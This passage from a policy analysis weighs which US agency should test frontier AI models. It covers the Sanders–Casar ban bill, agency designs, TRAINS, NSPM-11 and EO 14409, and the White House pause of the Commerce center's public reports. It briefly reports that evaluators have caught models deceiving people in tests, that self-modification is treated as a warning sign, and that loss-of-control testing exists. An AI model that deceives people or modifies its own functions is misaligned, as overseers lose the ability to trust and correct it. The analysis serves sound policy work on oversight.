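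Casar also described a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include deceiving humans, modifying their own functions and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. Evaluators have already caught models deceiving people in tests, so a strictly interpreted ban could cover much of what companies sell today. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign the department should watch for, which suggests the ban may be meant less strictly.

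Sanders and Casar's bill describes a decision-maker in detail but only sketches a testing program. In their summary, they promise "model review processes" but do not specify whether government employees, contractors or the companies would run the tests. They also do not mention the Commerce center, the national laboratories or the NSA there.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress soon, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, according to the Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported. Like all pending bills, the bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January.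 Sanders has since renewed his call for a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

### A department, an office or a commission

Other designs would give the government some of the same powers without a new department. They differ mainly in who controls the person in charge.

| Design | Who chooses the head | What the government could order |
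|---|---|---|
| Department of AI (Sanders–Casar) | Presumably the president with the Senate's consent, as for other cabinet departments | No development without a charter; no deployment without approval; removal of dangerous capabilities |
| Office inside Commerce (FRONTIER Act) | The Secretary of Commerce | Suspension or restriction of a model for up to 45 days, then for renewable 90-day periods |
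| Program inside Energy (S. 2938) | The Secretary of Energy | Surrender of code, training data and weights; no release for developers that refuse to take part |
| Five-member commission (Senator Michael Bennet's 2023 bill) | The president, with the Senate's consent | Compliance with rules for digital platforms, including some AI companies |

A president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at any time. Congress tried to give the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) more protection, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 2020. A commission divides control among several people whose terms end at different times, so one election need not change them all. But a commission decides more slowly, which is a serious drawback if the agency must stop a dangerous release within days.

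Sanders and Casar do not say in their summary how the department would be funded. If it relied on annual appropriations, Congress could shrink it whenever lawmakers lost interest. Developer fees would be steadier in a large industry, but there are so few frontier developers that a department funded by fees would lose much of its budget if one closed or stopped building frontier models.

Some senators would rely on existing agencies. A September bill would have the FTC enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Such a law would give the public more information about a model but would not have the government test it. Senate negotiators were also drafting a broader bill that month that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block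 unsafe models*). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released principles for regulation that included a federal testing role (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

Another suggestion is to have a commission study the choice first. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a bipartisan body of officials and private experts to work out what the government's role should be. The commission would not regulate anyone itself, but Baird would require some measures immediately, including independent reviewers embedded with developers. One of her precedents is the 9/11 Commission, which took about 20 months to report. Five months later, Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence, which the commission had recommended. On the same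 timeline, an AI commission that started in early 2027 might produce a law around the end of 2028.

### What would make a test result binding

A regulator needs several distinct powers to make a company act on a bad test result. Existing agencies have parts of some of these powers.

| Power | Why a regulator needs it | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | To learn that a model exists before its release | Nobody; Biden's 2023 order required reports from developers, but Trump rescinded it |
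| Access | To test a working copy, including one without safeguards, for long enough | The Commerce center and the NSA, only with the developer's agreement |
| A legal standard | To tell a company in advance what result counts as failure | Nobody, for frontier models in general |
| A hold | To keep a model off the market until it passes | No testing agency |
| Recall | To restrict a model that proves dangerous after release | Commerce's export-control bureau, for foreign users |
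| Penalties | To make defiance cost more than compliance | The FTC and the export-control bureau, each under its own laws |

The hold matters most for open-weight models. If a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can obey a recall by switching it off. Once a developer publishes the weights, people around the world may have copies, and a recall can't retrieve them.

Fair procedure also makes a decision more likely to survive in court. A company should know the standard beforehand, see the evidence against its model unless that evidence is secret, and be able to appeal. The FRONTIER Act provides for a short provisional order followed by a longer final one, which is a sensible compromise because it lets the government act before the dispute is resolved.

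Existing agencies could not safely rely on old laws for these powers. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance, and a general power to block frontier models would very likely qualify. The Energy Department's secrecy law comes closest to a power to hold back a model, but it covers only nuclear weapons information. In 1979 the government used that law to get a court order against a magazine, *The Progressive*, that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. The government might seek a similar order against a model that revealed nuclear weapon designs, but the law would not cover a model that was good at designing viruses.

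### The suspension of Anthropic's models

The government has already forced a frontier model off the market without a new regulator. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau acted against Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Congressional Research Service asks Congress to consider how the administration's suspension of access to an Anthropic model in that episode might affect companies' compliance and future policy.

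The bureau's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government restrict exports of goods, software and technology for national-security and foreign-policy reasons. Under the bureau's rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, so the bureau could direct its order at foreign nationals and not just at customers abroad. Even an order that does not mention Americans can affect them, because a company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to withdraw a model altogether, as Anthropic did.

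Export law lets the government act quickly and gives companies little protection, because it exempts the bureau from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review. Serious violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the Sanders–Casar bill. Using the law this way was also unusual, because the bureau had generally not treated letting a foreigner use software over the internet as an export.

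Export law controls who receives a technology, so it would be a poor tool against a model whose main danger came from American users or from the model itself. Opponents of a new regulator can cite the episode as proof that the government has enough power for emergencies, but the bureau needs no safety test before it imposes or lifts restrictions, and Anthropic had no published standard to meet to get its models back. A regulator with a standard, a test and an appeals process would constrain the government as well as the companies, a benefit that opponents of regulation tend to overlook.

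### Precedents from drugs and aircraft

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both approve products before companies may sell them, but neither does most of the testing. Drug companies run trials on patients, and the FDA reviews the data and inspects some of the sites. Aircraft makers test their own designs under FAA supervision, with some flights by FAA pilots. Both agencies are therefore stronger precedents for government approval than for a government testing program.

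OpenAI's plan would let a developer release a model if the government missed its deadline, and Congress once abandoned a similar rule for drugs. A 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but the drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object within 60 days. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. Doctors then discovered that the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and also required proof that a drug works.

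A drug company must also send the FDA its plans before it first gives an experimental drug to people, and the agency has 30 days to stop the trial. The development plans in the Sanders–Casar bill would serve a similar purpose. Such early review matters more for AI, because a model can break into someone's network during testing, while an unapproved drug harms few people outside the trial.

The comparison with drug approval is weaker when it comes to evidence. A drug is one substance that a company proposes for a particular disease, and a trial can count how many patients recover. A frontier model has many uses, and its behavior can change when someone gives it new tools. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in about ten months, and a developer may replace its best model more than once in that time.

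In aviation, as in AI, a few companies build very complicated machines, and their engineers know far more about them than officials do. The FAA therefore lets some of the manufacturers' employees approve work on its behalf. That system failed with Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing did not fully tell the agency about software that could push the plane's nose down, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA then grounded the plane for 20 months. An AI regulator that relied on company staff would face the same danger, though it could also use a power like the FAA's to suspend any model that still ran on the developer's computers.

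The FAA has decades of crash investigations to learn from, and engineers can calculate failure rates for many aircraft parts. AI regulators have only a few years of incident reports and no agreed way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. They could still require particular tests and refuse to approve models that failed them. But their approval would be weaker evidence of safety than an aircraft certificate, and the public might not realize it.

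### How long a new agency takes

Critics warn that a new agency would take years to set up while AI kept advancing. The history is mixed. Some regulators opened within months of the law that created them:

| Agency | President signed the law | Agency began work | Time | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | August 23, 1958 | December 31, 1958 | 4 months | Took over an existing aviation agency |
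| Consumer Product Safety Commission | October 27, 1972 | May 14, 1973 | 6½ months | Took over programs from the FDA and others |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | October 11, 1974 | January 19, 1975 | 3 months | Took over an existing regulatory staff |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | July 30, 2002 | April 25, 2003 | 9 months | Largely built from scratch |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | July 21, 2010 | July 21, 2011 | 12 months | Took over staff and duties from several regulators |
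| Chemical Safety Board | November 15, 1990 | January 1998 | 7 years | Built from scratch, long without funding |

Inheriting a staff is helpful but not essential, as the accounting board, a private nonprofit under federal supervision, shows. A new agency can go badly wrong when the White House and Congress lose interest, as happened with the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents.

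A new agency can also take well beyond its opening day to become effective. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced its first enforcement action in July 2012, two years after the law that created it. It issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013, and they took effect a year later. The Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013, because Republicans wanted to change the bureau's structure first. An AI agency on the same schedule would issue its first major rules about two and a half years after Congress created it, and it would also have to invent some of the tests.

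This matters especially for the Sanders–Casar bill, which makes the length of the pause depend on how quickly officials set up the department. Companies would have a strong interest in helping the department open, but anyone who wanted to prolong the pause could delay its funding or refuse to confirm its leaders. The "fully staffed" condition would also be hard to meet, since few agencies ever fill every post. Requiring Congress to vote on extending the pause after a set date would remove most of this problem.

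Congress could shorten the wait by moving the Commerce center's staff and agreements into the new agency, much as it built the FAA from an existing body. Commerce could use temporary powers in the meantime. But the center is small, so the new agency would inherit less than most of the agencies in the table did.

### Duplicated expertise

The Trump administration opposes AI-specific regulators in principle. According to the news site Forkast, all G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles at a meeting on September 1 and 2, which advise governments to apply each sector's existing rules instead of creating new AI bodies. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who co-hosted the meeting, argued that policymakers should not treat every new technology as "a first-of-a-kind policy problem".

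The advice works well for a medical chatbot or a self-driving car, because an agency already regulates the product. It works less well for a general-purpose model that could help someone make a virus, because the danger exists before the model is used in any sector. Existing agencies could each examine their own part, but someone would still have to make the final decision.

A more practical form of the objection is that a new department would have to recruit its own bomb designers, hackers and virologists from agencies that cannot easily spare them. It would also need its own secure buildings and classified computers. The sensible alternative is to let the regulator order tests from those agencies and pay for them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress split off from the Atomic Energy Commission, already buys technical work from the Department of Energy's laboratories. For this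 to work in AI, the law would have to set deadlines, because the NSA or NNSA might otherwise put its own missions first.

### Capture by the industry

An agency that regulates one industry can come to serve that industry's interests. Officials deal with the same few companies every week and may hope to work for them later. The Interstate Commerce Commission, founded in 1887 to restrain the railroads, is the usual example. Critics said it ended up protecting railroads and trucking firms from competition, and Congress abolished it in 1995. Leading AI developers might likewise welcome a license that smaller rivals could not afford.

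However, a regulator inside Commerce would deal with the same companies and would work for a secretary who also has to promote them. The risk of capture is a reason to license only the most dangerous models and to restrict the jobs officials can take after they leave, but it does not favor an existing agency over a new one.

### A target for the next administration

A separate agency is easier to attack than a few offices spread across large departments. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had its own statute, a national reputation and funding that did not depend on annual votes in Congress. But in February 2025 its acting director told employees to stop nearly all work, and in April the bureau tried to lay off about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 staff. A judge paused the layoffs, but in July Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding from the Federal Reserve by nearly half.

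Defenders of a new regulator can fairly reply that the Commerce center is even less protected because it has no statute. A statute at least gives employees and the public grounds to sue. An administration that wanted to stop testing could also neglect it inside Commerce, Energy or the NSA, where fewer people would notice.

A hostile president might instead keep the agency and misuse it. The power to refuse a release would let the White House punish a company that displeased it, and the administration's feud with Anthropic over military use of its models shows that such quarrels happen. Published standards, written reasons for each refusal and quick access to a court would make such retaliation harder. Congress would need to put these protections in the same law as the power to block a model, because a president who already had that power would have little reason to sign them into law later.

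## Which risks need which agency's knowledge and secrets

Every candidate to lead testing, including a new regulator, would have to borrow testers. Uren argued in May 2026 that no government agency has all the expertise needed to review a model, and few people in the debate dispute that. The disagreement is about how much of that expertise a lead agency can safely borrow. People who think the secret parts of testing matter most want an agency that already holds the secrets to be in charge, while those who think secrets play a small part prefer one that can talk freely with companies and scientists. How much secrets matter depends on the hazard, and only tests for nuclear weapons knowledge rely mainly on them.

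### What testers need for each hazard

| Hazard | Main federal experts | What requires classified information | What people without clearances can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | NSA, CISA, some national laboratories | Comparing a model with foreign hackers; attacking real classified networks | Try models on mock networks and public software |
| Biological weapons | National Institutes of Health (NIH), Army and Homeland Security laboratories, some national laboratories | Judging what foreign programs or known plotters lack | Write and grade expert questions; watch beginners work in a laboratory |
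| Chemical weapons | Army and Homeland Security chemists, Livermore | Details of some newer agents and of weaknesses in protective gear | Build expert benchmarks such as DualChem |
| Nuclear weapons | NNSA and its laboratories | Most of the grading | Test general physics and knowledge of site security |
| Radiological ("dirty") bombs | NNSA, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Homeland Security | Weak points at particular sites; intelligence on smuggling | Most of the technical questions |
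| Loss of control | No agency has long experience; the Commerce center has worked most with commercial models | Very little | Nearly all of it, if the developer cooperates |

Outsiders can learn a lot about a model's hacking ability by trying it on public software. According to Uren, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed about 270 bugs it found with help from Mythos Preview and other models. Mozilla gave much of the credit to its harnesses, the software around a model that steers it and filters out false alarms. A tester with a poor harness could therefore badly underrate a model, even with a top-secret clearance.

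Secrets are more useful for interpreting the results of cyber tests. The NSA knows what foreign hackers can already do, although companies see part of this too. For example, Uren describes a Google report on state and criminal hackers who got anonymous access to leading models, partly by cycling through free trials. Even the classified work could take place outside the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists points to research centers with secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers would still depend on the NSA for its latest intelligence.

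Biology has no counterpart to Restricted Data, the nuclear information that is secret by law. Much of what a weapon-maker would want to know is in scientific journals. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, so its secrets in this field mostly concern other countries' programs and gaps in American defenses. Testers have learned a good deal without those secrets. In 2025 the nonprofit SecureBio and its partners published a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialties. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) also reported expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology, based on a year of work across four model releases. Both results are far out of date as measures of what models can do, but they show that biologists can build a demanding test from unclassified knowledge.

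Secrecy can even do harm in biology, because a foreign government may mistake an official's secret test of whether a model will design a pathogen for work on a weapon. The Biden White House's October 2024 memorandum required a plan for classified chemical and biological tests to include safeguards against anyone mistaking them for weapons development. A civilian agency that published its methods would find it easier to prevent that mistake than an intelligence agency would.

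Chemical weapons are similar, except that the government has more recent experience with them. The Army made them for decades and finished destroying its stockpile in 2023. The Army's chemists work for the Defense Department but not the NSA, so they strengthen the case for a defense agency, but not for the NSA in particular. EO 14409 gives them no role.

Only someone who knows nuclear weapons secrets can check whether an AI model can reveal them. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, Heidy Khlaaf, a scientist with a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's nuclear safeguards "security theater" and argues that a classifier is pointless if the model never had access to such secrets. She may be right about a particular model, but people have worked out nuclear secrets from public sources before. In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons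 experience to design a bomb from open literature, and they produced a credible design in under three years.

A dirty bomb is much simpler than a nuclear weapon because it only has to scatter radioactive material. Most of the physics is public, so the Energy Department's legal control over nuclear weapon designs matters less here than its knowledge of where dangerous materials are and how well they are guarded.

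The important secrets in testing for loss of control belong to the companies. A tester may need training records, logs of what a model did inside the company, and the model itself months before release. Companies use their most capable models internally first and never release some of them, as Joe O'Brien points out in a set of expert reactions to EO 14409 (Rosen and O'Brien, *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*). Government clearances don't give a tester access to company records, so the tester needs the company's trust or a law that compels it to cooperate. METR and Apollo Research, two private groups that test for loss of control, have depended on trust.

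### How TRAINS works

The government already has a body for sharing this knowledge. TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security, is a taskforce that the Commerce center has chaired since its founding in November 2024. Its first members from outside Commerce were:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
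- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA;
- NIH, the government's main medical research agency.

The laboratories included Pacific Northwest in Washington State, according to PNNL (2024). By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies, but NIST does not name the new ones. The growth is also hard to measure because the founding group had five or more agencies, depending on whether one counts the NSA and CISA separately from their departments.

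Members can help test the models that developers give the Commerce center, so a biologist from NIH can help judge a model without NIH negotiating its own agreement with the developer. Members also lend equipment, develop tests together and run joint red-teaming exercises. The subjects listed in the founding announcement include conventional military capabilities and attacks on infrastructure.

How well this works is largely unknown. In its announcements, NIST has not named any model that TRAINS has tested, given any joint results, or said how many of the center's evaluations involved other agencies. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that TRAINS had not disclosed its benchmarks.

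The center's public work does not show that hackers, biologists and bomb designers can examine one model together. Its comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models is useful, but it used nine public benchmarks and an internal one, PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. The center could have run all of these without another agency's secrets.

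### The 2024 division of labor

TRAINS carried out National Security Memorandum 25, a plan President Biden had approved a month earlier. The plan made the AI Safety Institute, as the Commerce center was then called, the companies' main contact and divided the testing by hazard. President Trump withdrew it in June 2026, leaving piecemeal public rules.

| Task | Biden's October 2024 memorandum | Public rules in December 2026 |
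|---|---|---|
| Main contact for companies | AI Safety Institute | The Commerce center, under its own list of duties |
| Unclassified cyber, biological and chemical tests | AI Safety Institute | The Commerce center, under its own list of duties |
| Loss of control | AI Safety Institute, under the heading of "system autonomy" | No agency by name |
| Classified cyber tests | NSA | NSA, under EO 14409 |
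| Nuclear and radiological tests | Energy Department, mainly through NNSA | No public order; NNSA may continue under its existing powers |
| Classified biological and chemical tests | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute to plan them jointly | No public order |
| Sharing results | Agencies to send them to the institute within 30 days | No public deadline |

Classified testing for biological risks was already the weakest part of the 2024 plan, because no single agency would lead it. Homeland Security would supply threat information and help interpret results, Energy would provide secure facilities, and the two departments would plan future tests with the institute. Lawfare simplified this arrangement when it summarized the plan as making Homeland Security responsible for chemical and biological threats.

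The Biden administration also had little time to carry out the plan. The earliest deadline in its testing section fell in late February 2025, 120 days after Biden signed it and a month after he left office. The institute and its British counterpart did publish tests of one Anthropic and one OpenAI model in late 2024, covering biology, hacking and software development. But the full arrangement never operated under Biden, so neither its supporters nor its critics can cite results from it.

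### What NSPM-11 replaced

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which Trump issued on June 5, 2026, "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads it the same way in *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*. The 2024 division of labor therefore no longer binds any agency, even where agencies still follow it out of habit.

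NSPM-11 is mainly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. The Defense Department, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had until early October to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI systems. The methods cover systems the government may use, not companies' public releases. Biden's memorandum separated the two kinds of testing by leaving tests for government use to the agencies that would use the systems.

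Trump's list of recipients also omits the secretaries of commerce and health, who were among those Biden (2024) addressed in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The center that chairs TRAINS is in the commerce department, and NIH's biologists are in the health department. Trump may have omitted the two secretaries only because NSPM-11 concerns military and intelligence work, but as a result no presidential memorandum now sets out how they should share in testing.

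TRAINS probably still exists. Neither NSPM-11 nor any later public order abolishes it, and NIST says the center's duties still include working with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan also called on the center to lead national-security evaluations with help from agencies that know about weapons and hacking. But the plan set no deadlines for agencies to test a model or report their findings, so under these rules a busy agency can put off a request for help indefinitely.

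### One model, five arrangements

Suppose an American developer finishes a model that is better at hacking than any earlier model. It is moderately dangerous in biology, where it can help a trained student but not a beginner. Nobody has tested it on nuclear weapons. The developer offers it to the government 30 days before giving it to selected partners.

If Commerce were in charge, its center would have the model attack a mock company network and have outside experts grade its biology answers. Staff could do both without clearances. The center would ask the NSA how the model's hacking compared with that of foreign governments, and a few Commerce staff would need top-secret clearances for this. It would have to send the nuclear questions to NNSA, whose graders hold the Energy Department's Q clearance. The company would get all its results from the center. Most of the center's staff would learn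 only whether NNSA was worried.

The Energy Department could do more of this work itself. NNSA would supply the missing nuclear result, and biologists and computer scientists at the laboratories, many of whom already have security clearances, would do the rest. But the model's greatest danger is hacking, and the department would lack the NSA's knowledge of foreign attackers unless the NSA shared it. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the company would get a formal report and Congress would get summaries, but a browser maker whose product had a newly discovered flaw might not be warned.

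Under an NSA-led program like the one in EO 14409, the hacking score would almost certainly make this a covered frontier model. The company would learn of that decision, but perhaps not how the NSA reached it, because the order provides for sharing assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The biology result would not affect the decision. The nuclear test might never happen, since clearances for intelligence secrets do not by themselves give NSA staff access to Restricted Data, and the order does not require them to ask the Energy Department for help. For this reason, Theo Bearman, another contributor to Rosen and O'Brien's collection, wants such decisions to consider biological, nuclear and other dangers.

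A new regulator would order all three tests from other agencies and would need only a small cleared staff to read the results. Because it would be responsible for the whole model, it would have the clearest duty to notice if nobody had tested for nuclear risks. If Congress gave it the power, it could delay the model's release until NNSA finished that test. The company would get one decision, with written reasons that left out the secrets, but the decision would still have to wait for the older agencies' results.

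In a shared program, the Commerce center would receive the model and pass it to the NSA and NNSA, and all three would test it at the same time. This is the best arrangement in principle, but the 2024 rules would have made it too slow. NNSA had up to 30 days after receiving a model to finish an initial nuclear evaluation, and agencies had another 30 days to send their results to the center. A nuclear warning could have reached the center 60 days after the company handed over the model. The agencies might have moved faster, but a rule meant for emergencies shouldn't depend on that. New rules could require them to report serious findings within a day and submit the full write-up later.

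The shared program can catch combined hazards that a specialist in one field may miss. A model with only moderate biological skill might become more dangerous if it could also hack into a company that makes synthetic DNA and disable the screening of suspicious orders. An NSA hacker or an NIH biologist working alone would underrate that risk.

But someone has to be allowed to hear both sides. O'Brien recommends a reserve of outside experts who get clearances before an emergency. Three days after the order that prompted his comments, Trump told agencies in NSPM-11 to start building a reserve of AI specialists from outside government. The text does not mention clearing them in advance, which is the step that would save time.

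### Who settles a disagreement

Suppose the NSA wants a few partners to have this model for three months before anyone else, while the Commerce center thinks the company's new safeguards are good enough for a release next week. Under the 2024 memorandum, the NSA was to work "in coordination with" the institute, but that phrase doesn't establish which of them has the final say. Both the institute and the Energy Department were to report yearly to the president through the national security adviser, so the adviser would probably have had to settle such disputes. That might have worked for an occasional dispute, but not if one arose with every release.

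EO 14409 is clearer for cyber, because the NSA director makes the determination after consulting the others. But the Congressional Research Service told lawmakers in July that the proper roles for technical work, such as building the benchmark, were unclear. The Service's list of tasks puts the NSA first, as lead on the benchmark, though the order assigns that work to three departments jointly.

The lead agency should not be able to average the agencies' findings or put them to a vote, because a model that passes nuclear tests may still be able to shut down hospitals. Congress or the president could require that the final decision-maker receive each agency's finding in its own field unedited, and let the lead agency add its view of the model as a whole. Agencies would still disagree, but the lead agency could not suppress a warning it disliked.

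### Who speaks to the company

In 2024, if any agency found that a model could seriously harm the public, the AI Safety Institute would tell the developer and pass on advice about fixing it. The Commerce center still describes itself as industry's primary contact, but companies now have several other contacts in government. Treasury, the NSA and CISA designed the early-access framework with the companies. NSPM-11 also directs Defense, Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with AI companies to protect the companies' technology, and it requires agencies to coordinate these contacts only "when practicable".

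A company in this position may get conflicting instructions, or take its model to whichever agency it expects to be easiest. A single contact would prevent both problems, but technical work would slow down if every conversation had to go through one office. NNSA and Anthropic, for example, built their nuclear classifier by passing examples and corrections back and forth, which would have taken longer through a Commerce official. Anthropic also planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, so that other companies could work with NNSA too, according to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. It would be better to let specialists talk to engineers directly and have one office deliver formal findings and deadlines.

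### When the lead agency loses favor

The Commerce center's troubles in 2026 are the best available evidence on this point. In April it got a new director, who lost the job within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director, according to ABC News. Also in April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials, Kratsios and Cairncross, to help manage the center, Reuters reports, citing The Information. A White House official later gave coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason for the October plan to move three of the center's officials to the White House.

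That explanation counts against the view that sharing solves the problem, because coordination was supposed to be the center's main contribution. The official had an interest in blaming Commerce, and others say that being closer to the president could give the center more influence. Still, agencies have less reason to lend their best people to a taskforce when nobody knows who will run it in six months.

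A weak chair of the TRAINS taskforce would mainly hurt testing for biological risks, where the experts are scattered across several departments, and for loss of control, which no other agency has a public assignment to test. Even if the taskforce stopped meeting, the NSA would keep its hackers and its role under EO 14409, and the NNSA would keep its bomb designers and its secrets. A president or Congress could limit the damage by naming an agency responsible for each hazard and a deputy chair from outside Commerce who could keep the taskforce running.

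## Independence from politics and industry, and who sees the results

Testing does little good if the tester can't report bad news to the people who need it. In June 2026, administration officials told the Commerce center to pause its public evaluations, and by November its staff were reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics and the AI industry will shape the center's findings. The administration says it needs secrecy and better coordination. Giving the job to another agency would not remove the risk of biased findings, because each candidate has other interests that could affect what it reports.

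### The order to stop publishing

On June 9, a week after Trump signed EO 14409, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the center, then called CAISI, to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. According to the Journal, CAISI would probably continue evaluating models and working with other agencies.

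The officials had serious reasons for caution. They were increasingly worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Attackers can learn from a public report which model is unusually good at breaking into networks, and so which one to steal or trick, and the details of a test can help them too. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, strongly criticizes the order but accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. If CAISI published scores on a similar test, readers might also be able to guess roughly where the NSA had set its secret threshold.

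Later events strengthened the case for secrecy. VandeHei reports that AI companies and officials had kept the progress on code-breaking mathematics secret since the summer. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Publishing a detailed report in the summer could have given foreign code-breakers a head start.

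But the encryption case supports delaying publication until people can protect themselves, and the companies did eventually publish. It doesn't justify an open-ended halt covering every kind of result.

Senator Ted Budd (2026) made a similar distinction in his June 26 letter to Cairncross and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios. He supported the NSA's role and agreed that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American technology. But he asked the two officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers improve their tests. His wording would let officials hold back anything useful to an attacker. It would also leave the decision to them, and Cairncross had already helped order the halt.

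CAISI still published some results. On July 23, it and the UK's AI Security Institute released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a mock corporate network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of an attack's 32 steps, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. In another test, the best American models ran code of their choosing on the target in about 20 of 41 attempts, and Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. The assessment gives the American results as averages and does not name the models, so a business could learn much more from it about the Chinese product than about any American one.

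According to NIST, the center's later publications included an item on another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, and advice on handling incidents during training and testing. In November the center, by then called CAISSI, asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much AI adds to what a person can do. The Associated Press reported that month that the center had stopped publishing its research. That claim was too broad, but the publications were about Chinese models and testing methods, which are less likely to embarrass an American company.

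The public never had a right to the results for unreleased American models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the center's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. Officials could therefore stop publishing results without breaking a promise.

In August Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the top Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the halt. He was especially concerned about tests of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to publish such tests "as appropriate", but Khanna cited reports that it had stopped publishing them. A need for secrecy doesn't explain this well, because anyone can ask a public chatbot about Chinese politics and read the answer. CAISI may have stopped running the tests.

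### Closer to the White House

Under the October plan, three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House, where Cairncross and Kratsios would supervise them. Cairncross had helped to block these officials' reports. According to Reuters, the White House official who blamed coordination problems with Commerce also said the center's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's AI decisions.

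The Associated Press story in ABC News describes a looser arrangement. Two former government officials said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the story does not identify. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, but pointed to the new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

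A short reporting line has advantages. Without one, a test result showing that a model could shut down hospitals might have to pass through NIST and the Secretary of Commerce before reaching someone who could coordinate a response. Testers who work near decision-makers also learn which questions they need answered. Some people told the Associated Press that the center could gain prominence and perhaps money. Voters can also hold a president, unlike a laboratory director, responsible for ignoring a warning.

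Critics worry that officials might change or tone down the center's findings to please the technology industry. An informal arrangement adds to that risk because it may leave no record of who asked for a change. The Brennan Center notes that some AI developers have made large donations to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation.

Politics could also hurt a company, because a White House that disliked a developer might exaggerate a bad result about its model. In April Collin Burns lost his job as the center's director after four days, and Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility toward his former employer, Anthropic. There is no public evidence that officials have changed any of the center's findings, whether to help a company or to hurt it, but outsiders would have trouble detecting changes to a report they hadn't seen.

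Commerce scientists have faced this kind of pressure before. In September 2019 Trump said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and government forecasters in Birmingham told the public that it did not. After the White House intervened, department leaders pushed their parent agency to issue an unsigned statement criticizing the forecasters. The storm missed Alabama, so everyone could see that the forecasters were right. A false assurance about an unreleased AI model would be much harder to expose.

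Moving the tests to the NSA would still leave them open to political influence. The Brennan Center describes a politically motivated purge of the agency's leadership in 2025, and the NSA director also serves under the president.

### Other missions

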